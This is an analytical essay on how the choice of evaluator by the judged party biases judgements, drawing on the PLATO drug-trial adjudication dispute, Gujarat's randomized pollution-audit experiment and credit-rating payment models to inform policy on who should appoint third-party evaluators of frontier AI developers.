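The committee had 51 members. AstraZeneca's *Clinical Overview* (2009), part of its application to regulators, describes it as independent and blinded. It also says that the committee started with too few adjudicators for a backlog of nearly 10,000 events, so more were added. AstraZeneca acknowledged that this might have made their judgements less consistent. New members were therefore joining while the trial was producing results, when a record of who proposed them and why would have been especially useful.

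Serebruany and colleagues report that the FDA's inspector found no records explaining how the committee's members were selected, and that the committee's charter did not cover this. The FDA did confirm that AstraZeneca had approved how the committee was formed. The company knew about the selections and may have taken part in them, but it refused to hand over its communications with the committee's leaders and members. This is the critics' account of the FDA's work, and one of them, Thomas Marciniak, led the FDA's medical team on PLATO before he retired. He knew the files well, but he was also defending his own conclusions, since he had recommended against approving the drug.

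A sponsor's influence over who adjudicates does not by itself explain a result that favours the sponsor. Suppose AstraZeneca had picked adjudicators who were unusually quick to diagnose heart attacks. If they were properly blinded, they would have been equally quick to diagnose them in patients on ticagrelor and patients on the comparison drug. Their leniency or strictness would change the total number of heart attacks recorded without systematically helping either drug.

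The choice of adjudicators could have biased the result only if the adjudicators had some clue about which drug each patient received and judged the two groups differently, whether deliberately or through the allegiance effect. They might have seen the trial's secret treatment codes or guessed from the patient's file, since ticagrelor causes more breathlessness and bleeding than clopidogrel. The files could also have been more thorough for one group than for the other, in which case even a fair committee would have produced a biased count.

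Frontier AI evaluators have no such protection, because they nearly always know whose model they are testing. An AI developer that picks a lenient evaluator gets a lenient report on its own model, and no comparison group receives the same leniency. PLATO may therefore understate how much choosing the evaluator could affect results in AI.

### Testing the critics' figures

Serebruany and colleagues obtained the committee's decisions from the FDA through a freedom of information case. The dataset lists 10,704 events, of which the 1,878 most important made up the primary endpoint. The committee disagreed with the hospitals about 211 of those 1,878, and its decisions favoured ticagrelor in 139 cases and clopidogrel in 72. A decision favours ticagrelor if, for example, it adds a heart attack to the clopidogrel group. More decisions favoured ticagrelor in all three parts of the endpoint: vascular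 deaths (59 to 23), heart attacks (73 to 45) and strokes (7 to 4).

A net difference of 67 decisions was enough to affect the result. In the final count, the clopidogrel group had 1,014 events and the ticagrelor group had 864, a gap of 150. If each disputed decision added or removed one event, the gap would have been 83 by the hospitals' count. That fits reasonably well with the change in the hazard ratio from 0.92 to 0.84.

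Serebruany and colleagues claim that chance would produce such an imbalance in only one of about 485 trillion trials. This is a serious miscalculation. If each of the 211 disagreements were a fair coin toss between the two drugs, ticagrelor would come out ahead by at least 139 to 72 in about one of 430,000 trials. Chance is still a poor explanation, but it would produce such an imbalance about a billion times more often than they claim.

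A fair coin may also be the wrong comparison. If ticagrelor prevents heart attacks, patients on clopidogrel will have more of them, including more that hospitals miss. A fair committee that found the missed ones would then make more decisions that appear to favour ticagrelor. Clopidogrel patients had 54% of the events in the final count. If each disagreement had a 54% chance of favouring ticagrelor, a split at least as uneven as the real one would occur about 1 time in 3,300. If the committee mostly struck out events, a fair one would instead make more decisions that appear to favour clopidogrel, so the right figure depends on what the disagreements were about.

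The coin comparison also assumes that the 211 decisions were independent, which they may not have been. PLATO used a contested definition under which some patients counted as having had a heart attack because of their blood tests. One debatable reading of that definition could have settled dozens of similar cases. The imbalance would then reflect a few choices by the committee, and chance could explain it much more easily.

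Other parts of the statistical analysis are unreliable. Serebruany and colleagues give a ratio of 2.31 for heart attack decisions, with an interval from 2.79 to 43.94, and a ratio of 1.37 for strokes, with an interval from 2.66 to 63.28. Both intervals exclude their own estimates, which is impossible for a correctly calculated interval of this kind. The combined ratio of 2.51 is also higher than the ratio for any of the three parts, although a combined ratio would normally fall within their range. These errors don't change the count of 139 to 72, but they are a reason to rely on the count rather than the statistics calculated from it.

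Across all types of event, including bleeding, the disagreements were much closer to even, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. Serebruany and colleagues call this balanced, with a p-value of 0.79. A simple coin-flip test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so there may be a slight tilt towards ticagrelor, but that test overstates the evidence because many patients had several events. The near balance is evidence against the idea that the committee favoured ticagrelor at every opportunity, though it does not rule out favouritism in the cases that decided the main result.

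They also find it suspicious that the committee left so many events until 2009, after the trial had ended. AstraZeneca's shortage of adjudicators is an ordinary explanation for the backlog. The committee also decided 51% of the disagreements it settled in 2009 in ticagrelor's favor, compared with 55% in 2007 and 2008. If it had been trying to improve ticagrelor's results at the end, it would probably have favored the drug more often in 2009.

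Doshi's best evidence is a set of 20 deaths for which the adjudicators had major, unresolved disagreements about the cause. Seventeen of these patients were on clopidogrel and three on ticagrelor. More patients died on clopidogrel overall, but the difference was far too small to make that split likely. The trial still recorded a final cause for each death. In six cases, that cause changed whether the death counted towards the primary endpoint, and all six changes helped ticagrelor. Six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about once in 32 tries, so the six cases are weak evidence on their own. They add something to the larger pattern, though striking subsets are easy to find among more than 10,000 events.

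Serebruany and colleagues concede that the shift may have been chance and that they have no proof that anyone unblinded the committee or that its members were biased. Serebruany also has interests in the dispute. He sued AstraZeneca in 2012 in a whistleblower case brought in the US government's name, his company paid for the 2025 study, and he received money for a patent application on uses of prasugrel, a rival to ticagrelor. He has also taken consulting fees from the makers of both ticagrelor and clopidogrel. These interests don't change the counts, which Doshi partly confirmed from FDA records, but they are a reason to check his interpretation as carefully as AstraZeneca's.

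### The defence of the trial

PLATO's leaders have published dozens of replies to their critics. Lars Wallentin of Uppsala University and Robert Harrington, then at Duke University, chaired the trial's executive committee and have accused the critics of cherry-picking data and ignoring basic ideas about probability. In *Review of the accumulated PLATO documentation*, Wallentin, Becker and colleagues (2014) maintained that the full record supports ticagrelor's superiority.

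AstraZeneca's *Clinical Overview* reports that the committee judged a random sample of more than 5% of events a second time, before anyone revealed which patients had received which drug. The company says the committee's second decisions about the drug's effectiveness agreed with the original ones. This is good evidence that the enlarged committee was reasonably consistent. But a 5% sample would contain only about 11 of the 211 disputed decisions, too few to reveal a problem confined to them. The same committee also did the rechecking, so it could have repeated any bias its members shared.

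The death rate is a better argument for the drug. In the published results, 399 patients on ticagrelor died from any cause, compared with 506 on clopidogrel, a hazard ratio of 0.78. For deaths, the committee judged only the cause, so it could not have created this difference. Serebruany and colleagues accept that unfair adjudication doesn't explain it. The count is open to dispute, though, because Doshi found that the published paper had left out 45 deaths and that some dates and causes of death did not match hospital records. When AstraZeneca used survival information for all but five patients, the hazard ratio was 0.81, still clearly in ticagrelor's favour.

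The defence is weaker on whether the committee received equally good evidence from the hospitals for both groups. AstraZeneca monitored the hospitals in most countries, which meant checking how they ran the trial and recorded its data. Outside firms did all the monitoring in Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States, and ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel in those four countries. In the United States the hazard ratio was 1.27, although the confidence interval, from 0.92 to 1.75, included no difference. AstraZeneca attributed the American result to chance, the higher doses of aspirin that American doctors prescribed, or both.

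Wallentin and Harrington pointed to an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians" and said there was no reason to suspect that the choice of monitor had affected the results. Doshi found that the lead statistician, Kevin Carroll, had worked for AstraZeneca for more than 20 years and had been its chief statistician. The published paper described him as an independent consultant and did not mention his former job. It also did not compare the overall results at hospitals that AstraZeneca monitored with those at hospitals that outside firms monitored. Carroll replied that such a comparison made no sense, and that he had disposed of his financial interests in the company before submitting the paper. Even if the analysis was sound, people concerned about AstraZeneca's influence had reason to want reassurance from someone other than its former chief statistician.

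The US Department of Justice opened a civil investigation in October 2013 and closed it in August 2014. A spokesperson later told Doshi that Serebruany's allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join his lawsuit. Wallentin and Harrington said the decision should remove any remaining doubts about the trial's reliability. The decision is evidence against fraud, since the investigators had legal powers that outside researchers lacked. But a committee can be biased without anyone committing fraud, and the department did not publish a new judgement of the disputed cases. It also reserved the right to return to the matter.

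Later studies have not settled the argument either. Doshi describes a series that found no clear advantage for ticagrelor. Eric Bates, who helped write the American treatment guidelines that recommend the drug, wants experts to reconsider its place in them but sees no reason to challenge PLATO itself. He thinks newer patients have less risk for the drug to reduce because of better preventive care and wider use of balloon treatments and stents.

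### How often adjudication changes a result

Adjudication usually makes little difference to a trial's estimate of how well a treatment works. A 2016 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, found 47 trials in which both hospital doctors and a central committee had judged the same outcomes. The reviewers calculated each treatment's effect twice, once from each set of judgements, and divided one estimate by the other. A ratio of 1 means that adjudication left the estimate unchanged. Godolphin and colleagues report that the average ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04. Separate analyses gave ratios of 1.00 for ten cardiovascular trials and 1.02 for 14 stroke trials.

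POINT fits this pattern, with a hazard ratio of 0.75 using the adjudicators' decisions and 0.76 using the hospital doctors'. The adjudicators and doctors agreed on about 91% of the events in the main result. The adjudicators rejected some of the strokes hospitals had reported, but at similar rates in both treatment groups, so this barely changed the comparison between them.

Agreement was lower where the decision required more judgement. POINT's adjudicators and doctors agreed on 78% of major bleeds. In another stroke trial, ENOS, adjudicators and hospital doctors agreed only 54% of the time on whether the treatment had caused a serious adverse event, though they largely agreed on which patients had suffered one.

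By the same measure, PLATO's ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.92, or about 0.91. This is outside Cochrane's interval, but PLATO could still be an ordinary trial from the edge of the range, because the interval reflects how precisely the reviewers measured the average, not how much individual trials vary. The Cochrane average is also based on comparing committees with hospitals. To learn whether sponsors' influence matters, researchers would have to compare committees that sponsors helped to choose with committees chosen without them.

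An average near 1 can also hide a few trials in which a small number of decisions changed the result. Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations of how many mistakes it would take to do this. When mistakes fell evenly on both groups, doctors in one simulated trial of 5,000 patients had to misjudge about 65% of events. When the mistakes favoured one group, misjudging between about 2% and 6% of patients was enough. In PLATO, which was much larger, the net difference of 67 decisions equalled 0.4% of patients.

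Serebruany believes that PLATO is part of a pattern. In *Central adjudication of myocardial infarction in outcome-driven clinical trials* (2012), Serebruany and Atar compared it with two other trials in which adjudication had helped the sponsor. In one of these, TRITON, which tested prasugrel against clopidogrel, adjudication doubled the difference in heart attacks between the groups from 72 to 145. This made the result more certain but did not make the drug appear more effective, because the hazard ratio was 0.76 both before and after. A fair committee would produce the same result if it found extra heart attacks in both groups at the same rate.

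RECORD tested rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart attacks. After adjudication, the excess of heart attacks among patients on the drug fell from 24 to 8, and the hazard ratio fell from 1.42 to 1.14. But RECORD was open-label, so the hospital doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and those who had heard about the suspected risk might have been quicker to diagnose a heart attack in those patients. Correcting for such bias is one of the main reasons to have an adjudication committee. Adjudication could therefore as easily have removed bias as introduced it.

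Serebruany and Atar chose three trials in which the changes had helped the sponsor, so the comparison can't show how common such changes are. Some of their statistics are also doubtful. For example, they give a hazard ratio of 0.94 for PLATO before adjudication, but the 2025 paper gives 0.92 with the same p-value. The 0.92 figure fits that p-value and the number of events much better.

### What a selection record would have settled

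The evidence is strong that PLATO's committee changed the result, but not that it did so unfairly. The pattern of disagreements between the committee and the hospitals is hard to attribute to luck alone, but it could have arisen because adjudicators guessed the treatment, the files were uneven, the definition was contested, or the committee was right more often than the hospitals. AstraZeneca's role in choosing the members is consistent with all of these explanations, so it does little to distinguish between them.

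A proper record would have shown who nominated each adjudicator, whom AstraZeneca rejected, what ties the members had to the company and what the company told them. If the academic leaders had chosen everyone from a list drawn up before the trial began, there would have been much less reason to suspect that the company had hand-picked the committee. If AstraZeneca had rejected several candidates without giving reasons, regulators would have had grounds to investigate further while memories and files were fresh. Such a record would have been easy to keep, though it would not have proved that the committee's decisions were correct.

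Regulators could also have tested the decisions directly by having a new committee, chosen without AstraZeneca's involvement, judge the 211 disputed events from the original files. These events would have been mixed with undisputed ones so that the committee's members could not tell them apart. If the new committee had mostly agreed with the first, the hospitals were probably wrong, but if it had mostly agreed with the hospitals, the first committee's decisions would have been in serious doubt. Godolphin and colleagues put the cost of adjudicating an entire trial at between roughly £2,700 and £136,000 in the nine trials for which they had figures, whereas the US government spent more than $750 million on ticagrelor in 2022. According to Serebruany and colleagues, the FDA never set up its own committee.

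This test would be possible only because PLATO kept the hospitals' decisions alongside the committee's. In AI, a developer's staff and an outside evaluator may look at the same transcripts, but the published report often gives only their agreed conclusion. If both sides recorded their judgements before discussing them, a third party could later examine the cases where they disagreed. Developers could also keep records of how evaluators are selected. OpenAI has the right to approve the staff whom Transluce assigns to its pilot, and it could log whom Transluce proposed, whom OpenAI rejected and why.

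## Auditors and raters chosen by the firms they judge

The PLATO dispute remains open partly because nobody repeated the adjudication with a committee that AstraZeneca had no part in forming. Economists did make such a comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For two years, about half of a group of factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, while the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest. Few other studies show so directly what happens when firms lose control over who judges them, though the researchers also changed several other things.

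### Gujarat's old audit system

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the audit system that Gujarat's High Court created in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control industrial pollution. Each year, a factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

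Each plant in Gujarat picked its own auditor, and auditors worked with very little oversight, even though Gujarat already had licensing, a form of rotation and heavy penalties. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, and no team could audit more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that broke the pollution limits.

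The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave them only a cursory look.

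### The reform

The study covered all 473 plants that came under this part of the scheme in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them into a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
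- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks happened but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

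error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the errors for six water pollutants and for three air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks overall. An auditor could offset a reading that was too low with another that was too high, but the formula still gave auditors a clear reason to measure properly.

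Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. The researchers did not pass these results to the regulator. The readings let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

The legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit and only 7% were above it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

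The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the back-checks did not, which suggests that auditors falsified readings. The back-checks would have clustered there too if plants had cut pollution only as far as the law required, or if officials had set the limit where most plants could just meet it. The back-checks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inventing a figure slightly under the limit cost less than documenting a very low one, so some of the false readings made clean plants look worse.

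Under the old system, 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit, and auditors' readings were within it 29 percentage points more often. The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, leaving roughly five points of false compliance. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a back-check is weak evidence of false reporting. But honest auditors' errors would go in both directions and largely cancel out.

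Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, as nine had in the first, so the researchers could compare each of these firms with itself. This matters because better auditors might have been more willing to join the new system, which would make the reform look more effective than it was. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if it came from a plant in the new system. On a stricter measure, which subtracts the back-check from the auditor's own reading, the difference within firms was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The results suggest that the terms of the work changed what the same firms reported. This experiment randomised the whole arrangement in real jobs, whereas Murrie's experiment with forensic psychologists randomised the client in a staged case.

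About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the experiment, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of it came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also influence the 0.21 estimate, which drops to 0.11 if their readings are capped at the 99th percentile.

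The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty. Similarly, an AI developer that faces no consequences for poor evaluation results might carry on as before, even if the reports become more accurate.

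*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results from a parallel experiment in which the researchers roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This drop is too close to the audit result to prove that better audits work better than more inspections, but it suggests that extra inspections don't automatically lead to cleaner plants.

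### How much random assignment did by itself

The plants in the new system got random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks all at once. If their auditors became more honest, any one of these changes could be responsible, or the changes might have worked only in combination. For example, the data would be the same whether random assignment caused the whole improvement or helped only by making back-checks far more effective.

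Duflo and colleagues judged that their sample was too small to test each of the four components separately. To separate them fully, they would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants, one group for every combination of components. They instead offer weaker evidence on some of the components.

The bonus for accuracy is the easiest change to assess, because it began a year after the other three. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, which suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate. The researchers did not randomise the start date, so something else could have changed at the same time. But auditors in the new system had been reporting more pollution from the start, so the other three changes must have had an effect without the bonus.

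Back-checks may also have improved auditors' accuracy. Late in the study, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant in the old system became more accurate at other old-system plants. They may have realised that someone could now check them anywhere. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

They support random assignment only with an argument. If plants can still choose, an auditor known for leniency will keep getting work even when back-checkers occasionally catch it. If a lottery picks the auditor but nobody checks the readings, the plant can bribe the auditor. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring will still be tempted to make up the numbers. The argument is convincing as economics, but it implies that each part depends on the others, so it doesn't support adopting random assignment alone.

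Gujarat did more or less that. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that helped pay for the study, the regulator approved all three main changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. As of 2019, however, officials were still reading the reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie thinks a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been obstacles.

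3ie and J-PAL describe how Gujarat adopted the reform, but neither gives figures on whether audit reports stayed accurate afterwards. New independent measurements there would help show how well assigning auditors and paying them fixed fees works without back-checks.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules under which auditors "shall" be assigned at random, with fees left to later guidelines. But another clause lists, among an auditor's duties, audits assigned by the company behind a project. If companies can use that clause to pick their own auditors, random assignment will protect only some of the audits. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

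### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The safest bonds are rated AAA, and those below a certain grade are called junk. Investors once paid for ratings by subscription, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, is the financial counterpart of developer-pays in AI. Each agency knows that issuers can shop around for the highest rating.

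Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P charged investors until July 1974. Until then, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's, but afterwards there was no difference.

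The researchers used Moody's as a benchmark because ratings might have risen in 1974 for reasons unrelated to fees, such as a change in the economy. Such a change should have affected both agencies. The effect of the switch is therefore

(S&P − Moody's after the switch) − (S&P − Moody's before it)

On average, S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a rating category. The increase lowered interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. In the published version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit. An agency or an issuer would have gained most from generous ratings on those bonds.

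But the higher ratings weren't necessarily inflated, since S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and checked the ratings against what later happened to the companies. Agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default than those that charged investors. Where they were more optimistic, the companies were later more profitable. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gave the agency better access to private information.

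The disagreement is about why S&P raised the ratings it did. Weak companies had the strongest motive to seek a generous rating, but private information may also have been most useful for rating them. A link between raised ratings and larger fees is harder to explain by information alone. Both accounts could be partly right, since the issuer-pays model may have made ratings more accurate on average while inflating some of them. For AI, the second study is a reason not to assume that distance from a developer always makes an evaluator more accurate.

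### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Whatever its benefits, issuer-pays did not prevent a disaster in the market for mortgage securities, which are bundles of home loans sold to investors. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the ratings in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 of these securities in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 they had cut many of the AAA ratings to junk. The subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause" of the financial crisis, HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reported.

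Issuer-pays was part of the explanation. The investigators found that agencies were chasing market share and that investment banks were pressing them for better ratings. But *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also lists bad statistical models and too few staff, which could have led agencies to misjudge mortgages even if investors had paid them. Regulation added to the demand for high ratings because many institutions could buy only highly rated securities, so investors wanted high ratings too, not just the banks selling the securities. The law also barred the US securities regulator from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models. Nobody ran a comparison like the one in Gujarat, so we can't tell from the crisis how much of the error came from each cause.

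### When investors pay

One remedy is to charge the investors who rely on the rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for ratings but argues that removing the incentive wouldn't by itself make ratings accurate. A recent episode in American life insurance shows one way charging investors can fail.

Insurers must hold more money in reserve against investments with lower ratings. In 2017, the association of state insurance regulators proposed new charges that would cost some insurers more than others. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a study by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that the insurers that stood to lose most then made greater use of private letter ratings, which only the paying investor sees. Life insurers' holdings of bonds with such ratings grew tenfold, to $478 billion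 in 2025.

Drexler and Polacek compared how often these bonds defaulted with how often similar publicly rated bonds did. The private ratings were too high by about one notch, the smallest step on the scale, and by about three notches among bonds rated as relatively safe. The ratings were inflated even though investors paid for them, because these investors wanted a high rating more than an accurate one. They also found that some of the extra return on these bonds compensated investors for the difficulty of selling them, so treating all of it as hidden default risk would have overstated the problem.

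Smaller figures in circulation are less reliable. The regulators' association once compared 109 private ratings with its own staff's judgements. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the two differed by 2.74 notches on average, and by more at small agencies than at large ones. The association retracted the analysis after the industry objected, according to The Royal Gazette.

The same problem would arise in AI if a company that had already built its products on the model paid the evaluator, because the company might not want to hear that the model was unsafe. A donor or a government could also prefer a particular result. Having someone other than the developer pay helps only if the new payer wants the truth, and any design for pooled funding has to meet that condition.

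### Vehicle tests and factory audits

The studies of garages and factories described earlier help with two questions that Gujarat left open.

Chile's emissions tests became stricter when each local market had a single inspector. This evidence comes closer than Gujarat's to isolating the effect of choice, and it suggests that taking choice away from the client can help even without an elaborate package of other changes. But under a local monopoly, unlike random assignment, a driver knows who the inspector will be and can build a relationship with it, or bribe it, year after year.

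A numerical test does not guarantee honesty. New York's garages used a standard procedure with a pass mark, and competition still led them to misreport results. Gujarat's auditors also misreported, despite having measurements and legal limits. In both places, the numbers did let researchers detect the misreporting afterwards.

Factory auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the company buying its goods paid. Suppliers were not randomly assigned to either arrangement, so those that paid for their own audits might have had better conditions. Still, the pattern fits the other evidence. A buyer has its own reasons to avoid bad news, such as the trouble of finding a new supplier, but its brand could also suffer if bad conditions later became public.

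### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Most auditors paid by their clients presumably tell the truth much of the time, partly because a worthless opinion is hard to sell. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence from a companion study that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more under the old system. A plant that expected close attention from the regulator might have paid more for a report that would hold up, although the price difference doesn't establish the motive. False reports of compliance were still widespread, so reputation was not enough to keep auditors honest.

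The bond ratings of the 1970s are a more successful example. Issuer-paid ratings became better at predicting default, when they should have become worse if issuers had been buying good grades. The agencies' concern for their reputations is a natural explanation for why they used their new information honestly, since investors could see which companies defaulted and compare the two agencies' records. The study did not test that explanation directly.

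*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research on how a rating's audience affects the rater. Participants' ratings tended to favour the client's position, but less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Raters seem to show less bias when their audience can spot a bad rating. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

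*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* presents a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound whether issuers or investors pay, and regulators' reliance on ratings is a likelier cause of distortion than who pays. The data only partly support this. The private ratings of insurers' bonds fit the second claim well, but the mortgage ratings are a problem for the first, because two of the best-known firms in finance staked their reputations on thousands of securities that soon failed. Duflo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but that even very concentrated markets have not kept reports reliable without oversight.

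### Where frontier AI stands

Four features of these fields affect how easily a client can bend a judgement and how soon anyone would notice.

| Field | How measurable | When errors come to light | How many evaluators | Client's control of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits | High | Within days if someone measures again; otherwise perhaps never | 42 audit firms in the study's first year | Moderate; plants knew when auditors were coming |
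| Credit ratings | Moderate; default is clear, its probability is not | Months to years | A few large agencies and some smaller ones | Moderate; issuers hold private information |
| Vehicle emissions tests | High | At a retest; otherwise rarely | Over 11,000 garages in New York | Low; the inspector has the car |
| Factory audits | Mixed | Often only after an accident or complaint | Many | High; managers run the site and keep the records |
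| Frontier AI | High for some test scores, low for overall danger | From days to never | Few | Very high |

Some AI findings are about as measurable as a pollution reading. A second evaluator can give the same model the same hacking task and check how often it succeeds. Judging whether that success rate makes the model dangerous is more like assigning a credit rating, because it depends on who might use the model, what safeguards are in place and how the results will generalise. Honest evaluators can disagree about this, so a back-check that contradicted the first evaluator would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat, and a bonus for accuracy would be much harder to calculate.

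How soon errors surface depends on what the evaluator got wrong. If a report overlooks an easy way around a public model's safeguards, users may find it within days of release. A mistake about a model that the developer uses only internally could stay hidden for as long as the developer wants. Errors in estimates of rare disasters are even harder to detect. Suppose an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1% when it is really 5%. Ten years would pass without an accident about 60% of the time, and the evaluator would look right throughout. Defaults may have disciplined bond raters by damaging their reputations, but accidents would take a very long time to discipline AI evaluators in the same way.

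Frontier AI has only a few specialist evaluators, so it looks more like credit rating than vehicle inspection. Each evaluator's work gets more attention than a single garage's, which strengthens the argument that concern for reputation will keep evaluators honest. But there are also few developers, which gives each of them more leverage over an evaluator. The small field also limits the benefit of assigning evaluators by lottery, because the same evaluators will keep drawing the same companies. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments longer than a year may make sense where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier developer certainly does.

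AI differs most from Gujarat in the access evaluators can get. Plants in Gujarat knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls harder on those days, but the back-checkers arrived unannounced and sampled the same pipes and chimneys. Nobody can test a model on a developer's own servers unannounced. A back-checker would need the same version of the model, the original transcripts, enough computing power and permission to use them all. Random assignment and a fixed fee don't provide these, so a regulator or a contract would have to give evaluators a right to them that the developer could not withdraw. Transluce did not obtain such a right at OpenAI.

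## Deciding who appoints the evaluator

Governments have begun to decide which organisations are qualified to evaluate frontier developers, but they have mostly let the developer pick among them. Qualification rules achieve little if developers can choose their own evaluators. New York licensed the garages that tested vehicle emissions and Gujarat certified the auditors who checked factory pollution, yet both systems produced false passes while drivers could choose their garage and factories could choose their auditor. A government agency, an independent administrator or an insurer could choose the evaluator instead, and each option has supporters.

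### Whom the laws let choose

Several of these laws rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers.

- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, lets the developer choose. From 2028, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million "shall annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The state keeps no list of approved auditors. The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own safety framework but not its duty to report serious incidents to the state.
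- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the appointment to the developers that sign it. It asks them to use "independent external evaluators", but excuses a developer that searches early and can't find a qualified one. Separately, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint experts to do the work.
- Connecticut's pilot lets a state department approve the evaluators and companies decide whether to use one. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) summarises the pilot as "allowing DCP to approve up to five entities", DCP being the Department of Consumer Protection.
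- California's SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency designate IVOs. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it does not require anyone "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". A developer that wants an assessment picks the IVO and may pay it.
- California's AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. From 2029, "a person shall not offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It has no rule about who selects the auditor, so whoever commissions the audit can choose.
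- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would let developers choose under two separate duties. Large developers "shall retain a third party" for a yearly compliance audit, and that auditor needs no licence. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, "shall retain an independent verification organization that has been licensed" by the Commerce Department.

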